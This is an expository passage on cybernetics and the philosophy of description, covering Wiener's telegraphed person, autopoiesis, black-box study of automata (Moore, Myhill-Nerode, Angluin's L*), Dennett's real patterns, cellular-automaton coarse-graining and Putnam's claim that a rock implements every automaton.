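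Homeostasis also leaves out many of the questions that matter for personal identity. It keeps nearly everybody's temperature close to 98.6 degrees, so it does not distinguish one person from another. Memories do, but a memory has no normal value for feedback to restore. Wiener said that the individuality of a mind lies in keeping its earlier memories and continuing to develop along the lines already laid out. Homeostasis keeps the brain in a state where memories can last, but it does not determine their content. His account of identity therefore needs questions about memories as well as questions about homeostasis.

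### Organisation and structure

Maturana had faced the problem of choosing questions in the 1960s, when he was teaching biology to medical students in Santiago. By his account, the students wanted to know what had appeared with the first living things and stayed the same ever since. He could offer them a list that included reproduction, heredity, growth and irritability, but he couldn't tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was.

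Maturana and Francisco Varela eventually replaced the list with one condition. A living system is a network of processes that produces the components it consists of. They called this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the condition with a computer model of a minimal case.

Maturana also distinguished a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation consists of the relations between components that make the system the kind of system it is. The structure consists of the actual components, with all their properties and all the relations between them. The organisation thus includes only some of the relations in the structure, and systems with very different structures can share it. Replacing the metal strip in a thermostat with an electronic sensor changes the thermostat's structure but not its organisation. An organism's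 structure changes all the time, and as long as the changes preserve its organisation, it remains the same kind of thing. If they don't, it becomes something else, such as a corpse.

Unlike homeostasis, autopoiesis explains why temperature matters. If a body becomes too hot or too cold, the network stops producing its own components. Autopoiesis also excludes a heated bath, which holds its temperature but does not make its own heater, and a whirlpool, which does not make water.

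It does not solve the problem of the telegraph, however, because organisation in this sense determines only which class a system belongs to. All living people have the same organisation, including both twins in a pair. Maturana wrote that an observer can select different sets of relations from the same structure, and that each set defines a different class of system. A cow is a living system to a physiologist, and to a farmer it is also a means of turning grass into milk. Autopoiesis is a proposal about which relations to select to explain what makes the cow alive.

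In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos argue that only some materials can support a living organisation, although the distinction might suggest that almost any could. In their view, autopoiesis involves intrinsic instability as well as self-production, so its components must undergo the kinds of transformation and process found among molecules. Different molecules might work, but parts that merely stay in place and keep their shape would not. If Bich and Arnellos are right, Wiener's requirement that the telegraph rebuild a person in "appropriate matter" rules out many materials, and we would need to study chemistry to find out how many.

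### Recognising an organism and rebuilding it

Thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one person among the roughly eight billion alive, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Rebuilding that person would take far more information. Wiener estimated that the genes in a single germ cell must carry at least as much information as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. One copy of the human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possible, which amounts to up to six billion bits. Even this would not be enough to telegraph a person, since identical twins start with practically the same genes and end up with different memories. Wiener conceded that the scanner would have to send a probe through every part of the body.

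This looks inconsistent with describing an organism by answering certain questions about it. Part of the explanation is that what a message must contain depends on what the receiver already has, and the two tasks start from different sets of possibilities. The thirty-three answers select one of the people who already exist, so they don't need to specify what all those people have in common. The receiving machine has to select one arrangement from all those it could make out of its stock of matter.

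Wiener gave an example of this, though to make a different point. An architect in Europe can put up a building in the United States without sending any material across the Atlantic. He transmits drawings by Ultrafax, a fast facsimile system of the time, receives photographs of the progress, and sends back corrections. Wiener assumed a competent staff on the site, so the drawings need not explain how to lay bricks. Genes, too, can be a fairly short message because the egg already contains the machinery for using them. A telegraphed human being would also need such machinery at the receiving end, and the engineers who built the receiver would have to supply it.

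A probe that passes through every part might record only the types of cells and the connections between them, and the receiver could fill in the rest from general knowledge about cells. That would still be a description by questions, though the list would be very long. The designers of the probe would have to know which questions they could leave out. Suppose the strength of a memory depends on how many molecules of a certain protein lie at the junctions between some of the brain's cells. A scan that recorded only the connections would then produce an anatomically correct person with the wrong memories, and nothing in the record would reveal the error. To avoid it, the designers would have to know how brains store memories, which is knowledge of the mechanism.

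Wiener attributed the obstacles to technique. The probe would tend to destroy the tissue, and slowing the body enough to keep it stable during the probing would usually kill it. He remarked that a butterfly goes through about as radical a reconstruction when it is a pupa. A gentler probe would remove these obstacles, but it would not show which details are pattern and which are noise. Designers who did not know could record everything to be safe, but they would then be cataloguing the organism molecule by molecule, which Wiener said a description need not do.

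### The body that carries the pattern

Hayles objects that Wiener separates the pattern from the body too easily. She writes that when he compared two situations, he moved quickly to an abstract level on which they looked similar, and tended to lose sight of the "very real differences in embodied materiality" that his analogies did not express. She connects this with his working habits. He was too clumsy for laboratory work and left it to Rosenblueth and others. He would visit an experiment, take a few notes, and return to his office to work out the mathematics. His colleagues Walter Rosenblith and Jerome Wiesner recalled that he sometimes seemed unwilling to learn that the brain did not behave as he expected.

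The biographical part of this proves little, because a man's clumsiness doesn't make him wrong about homeostasis. The rest is harder to dismiss. An analogy between an animal and a machine rests on questions that have the same answer for both, and it gives no reason to expect the same of the next question. A person and a heated bath both return to their usual temperature after the room cools, but it would be a mistake to infer that both can keep doing so for a month without food.

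Wiener had conceded that organisms and machines differ in their mechanisms, and his pattern always needs something to carry it. So the best reply to Hayles is that Wiener separated the pattern from any particular body, not from bodies in general. His "hearing glove", which Hayles describes, supports this reply but also shows its limits. The glove turned sounds into vibrations on a deaf person's fingers, so the pattern of the sound passed from air to skin, much as Wiener's theory implies. But skin distinguishes pitches far less finely than the ear does, so some of the pattern was lost. How much of a pattern survives a change of carrier depends on the carrier, and the only way to find out is to examine it.

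### Purpose and need

According to Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The meaning of life*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas studied Wiener's cybernetics closely and concluded that it was reductionist. In Jonas's view, unlike an animal, a feedback device serves a purpose without having one of its own. A homing torpedo steers towards a ship because engineers wanted to sink ships, and it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits. An animal has to keep taking in material from outside to go on existing, so it has needs and pursues food because of them. Describing both as systems that reduce an error by feedback would leave out this difference.

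Wiener thought words like "life", "purpose" and "soul" were too imprecise for science. Viruses have some features of living things and lack others, and people can define "life" to include or exclude them. For his purposes, he thought, whether a machine is alive was also a question about words. This does not really answer Jonas, who could give up the word "life" and still point out that animals, unlike torpedoes, can starve.

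A better reply draws on Ross Ashby, whose work Wiener admired. Ashby considered a machine with a more or less random structure, in which states close to equilibrium last a long time and the others soon disappear. After a while, an observer will mostly find the machine in the lasting states, and it will seem to have been seeking them. Darwin had explained the apparent purposes of living things similarly, as what remained after natural selection removed badly adapted forms. If this is right, goal-directed behaviour can arise without a designer, so the fact that the torpedo was designed cannot be the basis for contrasting its borrowed purpose with the animal's own. But this does not explain need, because a boulder at the bottom of a valley is also in a lasting state and needs nothing.

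Autopoiesis comes closer to explaining need. A disconnected thermostat remains a thermostat for decades in a cupboard, but most bacteria without nutrients eventually stop replacing their components and fall apart. This difference lies in how the two systems are organised, and one can describe it by answering questions about what each would do if its supplies stopped. A pattern-level description can therefore include need in this sense, although temperature and the other usual homeostatic variables do not capture it. Maturana and Varela did not consider this a defence of purpose. They held that notions of purpose, function and goal were misleading and unnecessary for describing living systems. Varela later moved closer to Jonas, and drew on him in a paper with Andreas Weber published in 2002, the year after Varela's death.

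Jonas also thought that organisms have an inner side, so that hunger matters to the animal that feels it. Answering questions about a rat's blood sugar, or about how far it will run for food when starving, does not settle whether he was right. Nor would listing the rat's molecules, so this part of his objection counts against mechanistic descriptions as much as against Wiener's.

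## Automata studied from outside, as closed boxes

Wiener described organisms and automata in the same terms because he thought both adjust their behavior in response to messages from outside. The figures on his music box are the exception. They sense nothing, and someone who has watched them through the whole tune once can write down everything they will ever do.

A list of its actions alone would not describe Wiener's kitten, because what the kitten does depends on what reaches it. When a hanging spool swings to its left, the kitten catches it with its left paw, guided by messages from nerve endings in its joints, muscles and tendons. The same is true of the doors Wiener mentioned in New York's Pennsylvania Station, which opened when a passenger interrupted a beam of light. He added that when he gives an order and receives a sign that it has been carried out, it makes little difference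 to him whether the signal passed through a person or a machine.

This suggests a method for studying both, which is to record what goes in and what comes out and to leave the inside alone.

### The behaviouristic method

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow named the method and defined its terms. A *behaviouristic* study examines an object's output (any change the object produces in its surroundings) and how that output depends on the input (any outside event that changes the object). A *functional* study examines the object's structure and properties. Many philosophers now use "functional" for descriptions that leave the structure open, which is nearly the reverse of the 1943 usage.

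The paper then classifies behaviour by successive divisions. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A homing torpedo is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its orderly movement is not directed to any final condition. Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback from the goal along the way, and some of that is predictive, as when a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes prediction of a higher order, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

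Rosenblueth and colleagues limited this likeness between animals and machines to behaviour. A television receiver of the time scanned an image point by point, at about 20 million points a second, whereas the human eye takes in an image all at once with about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods. An engineer who wanted a robot that behaved like an animal would have built it from metal and vacuum tubes, not from proteins.

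Comparing behaviour produced one good hypothesis about a mechanism. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether anything like the widening swings of an overcorrected gun happened in people. It does in some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings wider and wider until the water spills. The 1943 paper proposes that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Behaviour alone could not confirm this, because delayed signals and overly strong corrections can both make a system oscillate. A physiologist would have to examine the cerebellum to find out which was the cause.

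The three authors sometimes argued from internal mechanism too. They classed a snake's strike at a frog as behaviour without feedback because nerve impulses would probably not have time to travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles. A strict behaviourist would have had to move the frog during the strike and observe whether the snake corrected its aim.

### The pilot nobody could question

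*The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) traces the closed-box method to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime anti-aircraft predictor. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, and nobody on the ground could see the pilot or ask him what he intended. In an interview with the same title (Najafi and Galison, 2003), Galison explains that Wiener therefore treated the pilot and the plane as one machine. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, the calculation was the same whether the cause was a design fault, the pilot's handling or a gust of wind. Galison says that the term "black box" also comes from wartime radar work, in which engineers relied on what a circuit did without having to understand its layout.

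The predictor began each run with no data and built up a statistical description of one pilot's flying. Officials who saw it found its predictions uncanny, but the predictions reached only a couple of seconds ahead, which was too little for a gunner. Data from one pilot were also little use for predicting another's flying. One would expect a description that ignores causes to fail in these ways. For example, rocking caused by gusts stops when a plane reaches calm air, but rocking caused by a design fault continues.

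Wiener then applied the same treatment to the Allied gunner, whom he could have questioned, and later to the nervous system and the mind. In 1944 the psychologist Edwin Boring gave him a list of 14 psychological properties to reduce to inputs, outputs and circuits. Galison's history shows that Wiener first ignored the inside because he had no access to it. That reason doesn't apply when access is available, though the history doesn't show that Wiener was wrong to extend the treatment to these other cases.

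### Taylor's brick

Richard Taylor's example of a submarine on a cable has already shown how hard it is to recognise feedback from behaviour alone. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Taylor also argued that the 1943 definitions were far too broad. The definition of behaviour covers any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. He thought the definition of purpose was no better, because it would include a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by, since the brick also reaches a final condition in relation to something else.

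Taylor also asked about roulette wheels, which the 1943 paper gives as an example of a machine designed to have no purpose. He wanted to know whether a lead weight on the rim would give the wheel one. Najafi and Galison recount that Wiener and Rosenblueth said it would, and added that the weighted wheel was passive, whereas a guided missile is active.

Taylor was right that they gave up much of the ordinary meaning of "purpose" by accepting the wheel. But they kept a distinction that an observer can often test from outside. The brick lands in the same place even if the passer-by steps aside, whereas the torpedo turns if the ship changes course. However, the submarine on the cable would also pass this test.

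### Closed boxes and open ones

Rosenblueth and Wiener took a more moderate position in *The Role of Models in Science* (1945). Shalizi, in *Opening a Closed Box*, calls the paper one of the first self-conscious accounts of how and why scientists use models. In a closed-box problem, a fixed set of inputs determines a fixed set of outputs, and the investigator has access to nothing else. They observed that different physical structures can give the same outputs for the same inputs. If such structures were in closed boxes, an investigator could tell them apart only by adding new inputs or outputs.

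They regarded the difference between closed and open boxes as one of degree. They held that every scientific problem begins with a closed box and that science advances by opening it step by step. An investigator may still choose to leave some inner compartments closed because only their behavior matters for the problem. For example, someone repairing a thermostat opens the case but doesn't need to open the mercury switch.

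Opening every box would not help either. Rosenblueth and Wiener held that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough to grasp without replacing it by a simpler model, a view Podnieks (2018) quotes in *Philosophy of Modeling*. They joked that "the best material model for a cat is another, or preferably the same cat", a line that BioMed Central's *how to model a cat and how not* (2014) repeats for today's biologists. In 1965 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made the investigator part of the definition of a model. By his definition, which Podnieks also quotes, one object is a model of another to the extent that an observer can use it to answer the questions that interest him. Whether a record of inputs and outputs is a good model therefore depends on what the observer wants to know.

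Ashby gave the fullest instructions for studying a closed box in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In his example, an engineer receives a sealed box with terminals and may do anything to it except open it. The engineer records what he does and what follows. For instance, at 11.18 he does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second, and at 11.19 he pushes a switch and the note rises to 480. Ashby called this record the protocol, and held that everything one can learn from the box is a re-coding of the protocol.

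The engineer then looks for a set of variables whose present values, together with the input, determine their next values. For a swinging pendulum, he needs both the angle and the velocity, because a pendulum at five degrees may be moving either way. If he cannot measure the velocity, he can use the previous angle instead, since two angles in a row show which way the pendulum is moving and how fast.

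Ashby concluded from cases like this that an observer who cannot see part of a system can often make it predictable again by taking its past into account, and will then say that the system has a memory. He imagined visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes by. The visitor cannot explain this until the friend says that a car ran over the dog six months earlier. Someone who could inspect the dog's nervous system would not need this history, because the accident's effects are part of the dog's present state.

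### A box with one button

The limits of this method are easiest to see in a simple box. Suppose it has one button and one lamp, and the lamp is on whenever somebody has pressed the button an odd number of times since the last reset. Any one of three machines might be inside.

Machine A has two states, "even" and "odd", and each press switches it from one to the other. Machine B has a wheel with four positions, numbered 0 to 3. Each press moves the wheel forward one position, returning to 0 after 3, and the lamp is on at positions 1 and 3. Machine C works like A for the first million presses, then jams, and further presses do nothing.

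No sequence of presses, however long, can distinguish A from B. Every press moves B's wheel between an even and an odd position, so its lamp goes on and off exactly as A's does. Someone listening at the case might hear the wheel click differently at position 0, but that would be a new output. A test can expose C, but only if it includes at least 1,000,001 presses, because the lamp should come on at the 1,000,001st press and stays off. C must count its presses, so it needs 1,000,001 states, which twenty on-off switches can hold.

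Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines*, studied what an experimenter can learn about a finite automaton by choosing its inputs and reading its outputs. He proved that no finite experiment of this kind can identify the machine, because some other machine would have given the same results yet differs in a way that a further experiment could reveal. For A, one such machine behaves identically during the experiment and jams just after it ends.

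It can do so if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. Moore's results imply that if two machines with m and n states differ in behaviour at all, some sequence of at most m + n − 2 presses will show it. For A and C this limit is 2 + 1,000,001 − 2 = 1,000,001, exactly the number needed. Someone who knows that the box has no more than four states can therefore press the button four times, see the lamp alternate, and be certain that it always will. But the experimenter has to learn the limit on states from something other than the lamp.

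More buttons make testing much harder. A lock with ten buttons and a six-digit code needs only seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far. Pressing the correct six digits is enough to distinguish it from a dummy that never opens, but an experimenter who does not know the code may have to try a million codes. Moore used combination locks to make this point.

He also described a machine for which an experimenter can distinguish any given pair of states, but no single experiment always reveals which state the machine started in. Any input that distinguishes some of the possible starting states sends others into the same state, after which the experimenter can no longer tell which of those the machine started in. Several copies in the same starting state would solve the problem, because the experimenter could try a different input on each, but a biologist with only one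 animal does not have this option.

### Histories that make no difference

In the late 1950s, the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed how to describe what A and B have in common without mentioning either machine. They compared histories, meaning sequences of presses since the last reset. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every further sequence w, the lamp is in the same condition after u followed by w as after v followed by w. Three presses are equivalent to five but not to four, because the lamp already differs after three and four. The box's histories fall into two classes, those with an odd number of presses and those with an even number.

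By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can produce a given behaviour if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest such automaton has exactly one state for each class. Machine B has more states than it needs, since positions 1 and 3 lead to the same lamp signals for ever, and merging the equivalent positions turns B into A. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, started from Myhill's then unpublished work. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes their description of an automaton as a black box that answers questions with "yes" or "no".

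The classes are a pattern because they stay the same whatever the box is made of. They also constrain the mechanism. Any box that tracks whether the number of presses is odd or even must be in different states after odd and even numbers of presses, so we know without opening it that it has at least two states.

Sometimes one can know in advance that a box will fail. Suppose a box has a red button, a green button and a lamp, and its maker promises that the lamp will be on exactly when both buttons have been pressed the same number of times. One red press, two red presses, three red presses and so on all belong to different classes, because each needs a different number of green presses to light the lamp. There are infinitely many of these classes, so no finite automaton can always behave as promised.

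These results still depend on what the observer records. The computer scientist Robin Milner described two machines that permit the same sequences, button a followed by either b or c. After a is pressed, one machine leaves both b and c free, while the other locks one of them, and which one it locks varies from run to run. An observer can tell the machines apart only by recording locked buttons as well as the sequences that can succeed. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* replies that yes-or-no automata are black boxes designed to hide such differences, so the problem is the choice of output, not automata theory.

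### Learning an automaton by asking

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm, called L*, that uses the Myhill-Nerode classes to learn an automaton. The learner may ask two types of question. It may ask for the box's answer to any sequence of presses, or it may propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is right. A teacher then either agrees or gives a sequence for which the proposed automaton's answer is wrong.

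The learner keeps a table in which each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each entry is the box's output. If two rows differ, their histories belong to different classes. For the box with one button, the lamp is off after no presses and on after one, so the learner begins with two classes. It then tries two presses, finds the lamp off, and, with no evidence of a third class, proposes machine A. If A or B is in the box, the teacher agrees and the learner is finished. If C is in the box, the teacher replies with a sequence of at least 1,000,001 presses, and the learner adds rows and columns until it has found every state.

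Angluin proved that if the smallest correct automaton has n states, the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals. The total work grows only as a polynomial in n and in the length of the longest sequence the teacher supplies. With outside testing alone, opening the lock in the example could take a million attempts. Angluin's learner avoids this search because when it proposes a lock that never opens, the teacher has to reply with a sequence that opens the real lock, which reveals the code.

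A real investigator seldom has such a teacher and needs some substitute. Angluin suggested random tests. With enough of them, the proposed automaton will probably be right about most sequences of the kind that the tester draws, but tests of at most a thousand presses will never reveal that C jams. L* also requires a box with finitely many states that always responds in the same way, and the learner has to reset it before each sequence. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later found a way to do without the reset.

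Researchers have applied these ideas to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next. Such a network on a digital computer is a finite automaton, but it has too many states to draw. A hundred 32-bit numbers allow up to 2^3200 states. From the 1990s on, researchers extracted small automata by dividing the possible lists of numbers into regions and recording which region led to which. This method examines the network's internal numbers, so it does not treat the network as a closed box. Jacobsson's CrySSMEx (2006), which cites Moore, also works this way and refines the regions as it goes.

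Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018), used L* and ran the trained network to classify single sequences. To check whether a proposed automaton was correct, they looked inside the network and compared the automaton with a coarse division of the network's internal states. Where the two disagreed, they used the network's own classification to decide whether to correct the automaton or refine the division. One network, trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses, had classified every string in its test set correctly. The search, guided by the network's internal states, still found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extracted automaton remains a conjecture about untested strings.

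### Von Neumann's doubt

All these methods assume that a device's behaviour is easier to describe than its mechanism. The mathematician John von Neumann explained why he doubted this for complex automata in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann accepted the theorem but questioned whether such descriptions are always practical.

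Von Neumann's example was recognising a triangle. One sentence can define a triangle, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides and triangles that an artist has only suggested by shading. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of the ability to see that one thing looks like another. He thought that a full description of this ability might be unmanageably long, and that the wiring of the visual brain might be its simplest description. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he generalised the claim, saying that it is easier to describe what a simple automaton does than to describe the automaton itself, but that the reverse is true of complicated ones.

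This is false as a statement about length. Anyone with a complete wiring diagram can describe the behaviour by giving the diagram and adding "it does whatever this does". The shortest description of the behaviour is therefore at most a few words longer than the shortest description of the device.

The claim is more plausible if a description of behaviour must be one that people can use without the device, such as a table of answers. For a device with 20 on-off inputs, the table has 1,048,576 lines, and for one with 60 inputs it has more than 10^18, while the circuit may have a few hundred parts. But a long table does not prove that the behaviour is hard to describe. A device that reports whether an odd number of its 60 inputs are on has a table of the same length, although one sentence is enough to describe what it does.

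Another useful description would be a rule that predicts what the device will do without going through all its steps. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will stop, and some of those programs are short. When Arthur Burks edited the Illinois lectures after von Neumann's death, he asked the logician Kurt Gödel which theorem von Neumann could have had in mind. Gödel suggested that a complete description of a universal computing machine's behaviour might be infinite, because no procedure predicts all of it and one could only list the cases. Turing's result does not apply to a finite automaton, since one can always run it until a state repeats, but with 2^3200 possible states that could take longer than a human lifetime.

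So von Neumann was right about many complete descriptions that are meant to replace the device. Wiener had asked only for the answers to certain questions. Perhaps nobody can write down everything that people will accept as a triangle, but an experimenter can still ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether they recognise one that is upside down.

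## When a pattern is really in the system

Observers choose which questions to ask, so they may invent some of the patterns they report. After a hundred coin tosses, for example, anyone can define an improbable class of outcomes that includes the result. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that does not depend on the observer. By this test, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list of the items.

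The made-up class fails this test. "All heads" describes a hundred tosses in two words, but the jumble in a made-up class has to be written out in full. Giving the jumble a short name, such as "Alf", does not help, because the system of names has to cover all 2^100 possible sequences, and most of the names must therefore be about 100 bits long. Dennett based the test on the work of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who counted a series as random if the shortest program that produces it is about as long as the series.

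### Bar codes with noise

Dennett illustrated the test with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, a program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, making five black bars. It also changed some dots at random, from 1 per cent in the cleanest picture to 50 per cent in the noisiest.

Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The cleanest picture has about nine wrong dots, and giving the position of each takes ten bits, so the rule for the bars plus the list of exceptions takes little more than 90 bits. At 10 per cent noise, such a list saves nothing, because ninety exceptions take 900 bits. But the bars are still visible at 25 and 33 per cent noise, and Shannon's theory of coding shows why these pictures also pass the test. If each dot has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, a good code can record all the errors in about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits in total.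 At 33 per cent it needs about 823 bits, and at 50 per cent it needs all 900. By this test, the picture with 50 per cent noise contains no bars, although the same program printed it.

A pattern can pass the test without anyone noticing it. Rewriting one of the noisier pictures as a string of hexadecimal digits, with one digit for every four dots, would hide the bars from most people, but the shorter description would still exist. The presence of a pattern is a fact about the data, but seeing it depends on the viewer's eyes and knowledge and on how the data are presented.

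People often don't need to know which dots are exceptions, and may want to know only that the picture shows a bar code with 25 per cent noise, or just that it shows a bar code. These descriptions are wrong about some dots, but someone who bets on each dot according to the bars will still win three times out of four.

### Gliders

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Time advances in ticks. If exactly two of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off.

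Suppose only three cells are on, side by side in a row. The two end cells have one "on" neighbour each, so they go off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below it have three each, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it turns back into a row.

A *glider* is a shape made of five cells that are on. After four ticks, the same shape appears one cell further along a diagonal. Cells only turn on and off, but "a glider moves diagonally" describes what happens very well. We can use it to predict that in 400 ticks the glider will be 100 cells further down and 100 to the right. Making the same prediction with Conway's rule means checking the eight neighbours of about 25 cells at every tick, or about 80,000 checks in total.

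Reasoning about gliders is shorter than calculating every cell, but it is usually right rather than always right. It works only if the glider meets nothing on the way. Another small shape, the *eater*, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

### The intentional stance

Streams of gliders can carry signals, so it is possible to build a computer in the Game of Life. Dennett cites an estimate by the writer William Poundstone that a self-reproducing machine with a general-purpose computer inside it would take about 10^13 cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Such a machine could play chess against itself. An observer could predict its next move by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out the best move for White.

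Dennett calls this second method the *intentional stance*. It means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those goals if the beliefs are true. People take this stance towards each other all the time, and now towards language models as well. It lets anyone predict that a man will duck if somebody throws a brick at him, which nobody could do by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the same way as the bars in his pictures, because talking about them compresses a huge amount of detail and still gives predictions that are mostly right. He contrasts this with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere, but he says people have only got rich by selling those patterns to others, never by betting on them.

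The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if the brain contained matching structures, partly hidden by noise. Dennett answered with another set of pictures. He scattered black dots around five centres, so that the bars had blurred edges, and then repeatedly chose three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced fairly sharp bars, though no step specified where a bar should end. A close look shows that the two sets of pictures differ, because the new bars sometimes end one dot too early or too late, but "bar code" is a good short description of both. A successful description in terms of beliefs therefore does not show that the brain stores beliefs one by one, and to find out whether it does, one has to examine the brain.

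### Simplifying automata

Dennett chose his examples by hand, but the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched for patterns systematically in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They used automata made of a single row of cells, each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next state for each of the eight possible arrangements of three cells, so there are 2^8, or 256, such rules.

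Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic. A cell that is on represents a car, and at each tick a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into pairs and recorded only whether each pair contained no cars, one car or two. This is a *coarse-graining*, which replaces many detailed states with one state of a simpler description. They checked whether the numbers in three neighbouring pairs always determine the number in the middle pair two ticks later. For rule 184 they do, and the result is a new automaton with three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Simplifying the starting row and then running the new automaton always gives the same answer as running the full automaton and simplifying at the end.

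Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to simplify 240 of the 256 rules in this way. They suspected that they failed with the other 16 only because trying larger groups of cells would have taken too much computing power, but they could not rule out a deeper reason. Rule 146 is one of the 240, although its behaviour looks random. If one groups its cells in threes and records only whether all three are on, the resulting pattern follows a very simple rule in which solid blocks shrink at a steady rate. This pattern stays the same when one changes a detail that the grouping ignores, even if the change alters the full automaton's course without limit.

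The result is relevant to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's suggestion that many complex systems are *computationally irreducible*. The only way to know the state of such a system after a million steps is to carry out all of them or do an equally long calculation. Israeli and Goldenfeld had argued in an earlier paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, that scientists usually want only coarse-grained information, which may be predictable even when the details are not.

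Rule 110 is a good test because it can carry out any computation, so no general method can answer every question about its future. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a predictable simplification of it, but they admit that it is trivial. Rule 110 can never produce certain sequences of five cells, and the simplification only tracks whether a block contains one of them, which is never the case after the start. They had a better result with a 14-state automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can also carry out any computation. The designers had left part of its rule table blank, and with the blanks filled in a certain way, it simplifies to a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. This simple version correctly describes three kinds of structure that persist in the original and ignores everything else. So a system can be unpredictable in detail and still have some predictable features,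 although these may not be the features that anyone wants to know about.

An observer cannot impose such a simplification at will. Grouping the cells in pairs and reducing each pair to "on" or "off" works for about a third of the 256 rules. When Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to reduce four-state automata with randomly chosen rules to two states, they succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. They conclude that the system determines which simplifications are valid, and observers choose among them according to their interests.

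### When two observers disagree

Observers can therefore describe the same system differently without either being wrong. In Dennett's example, Jones uses the plain bars to predict the dots in the picture that has 33 per cent noise, while Brown has found some regularity in the errors and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says that part of what Jones calls noise is pattern. Jones replies that his method is easier and that he makes just as much money by placing more bets. Both have found a real pattern, but Brown is right that there is more to find. Recording Brown's errors takes about 258 bits and recording Jones's takes about 823, so Brown's description of the picture is shorter as long as his rule is less than about 565 bits longer than Jones's.

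In Dennett's harder case, Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella, and for years their predictions are equally good. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can explain his error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Such rival descriptions can give different predictions, unlike the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, to which the philosopher Donald Davidson had compared them.

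This conclusion still leaves facts about what Ella will do and about how well each method predicts her. Dennett accepts that enough physical detail would reveal in advance what she will do. If each method is right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68 per cent of the questions and be right on about 94 per cent of those. Where they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so someone who knew both methods would still be right only 80 per cent of the time overall. But she would know which predictions to trust, which neither man can tell from his own method, and that is a reason to say that both patterns are in Ella's behaviour. There may be no answer to the question of which set of beliefs is really hers.

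### The rock that runs every program

We can accept two good descriptions of one system, but descriptions would be useless if every description fitted every system. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that something close to this is true of automata. David Chalmers sets out Putnam's argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

Suppose an automaton without inputs switches back and forth between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam argued that the rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly. Let s1 be the set of exact states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. If "a" means being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "b" means being in s2, s4 or s6, then the rock goes through a,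 b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We can match the rock to any other automaton without inputs by grouping the minutes differently.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, with the example of a wall that supposedly runs the word processor WordStar. In The New York Review of Books he drew the general conclusion that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He meant that a thing computes only because somebody describes it that way.

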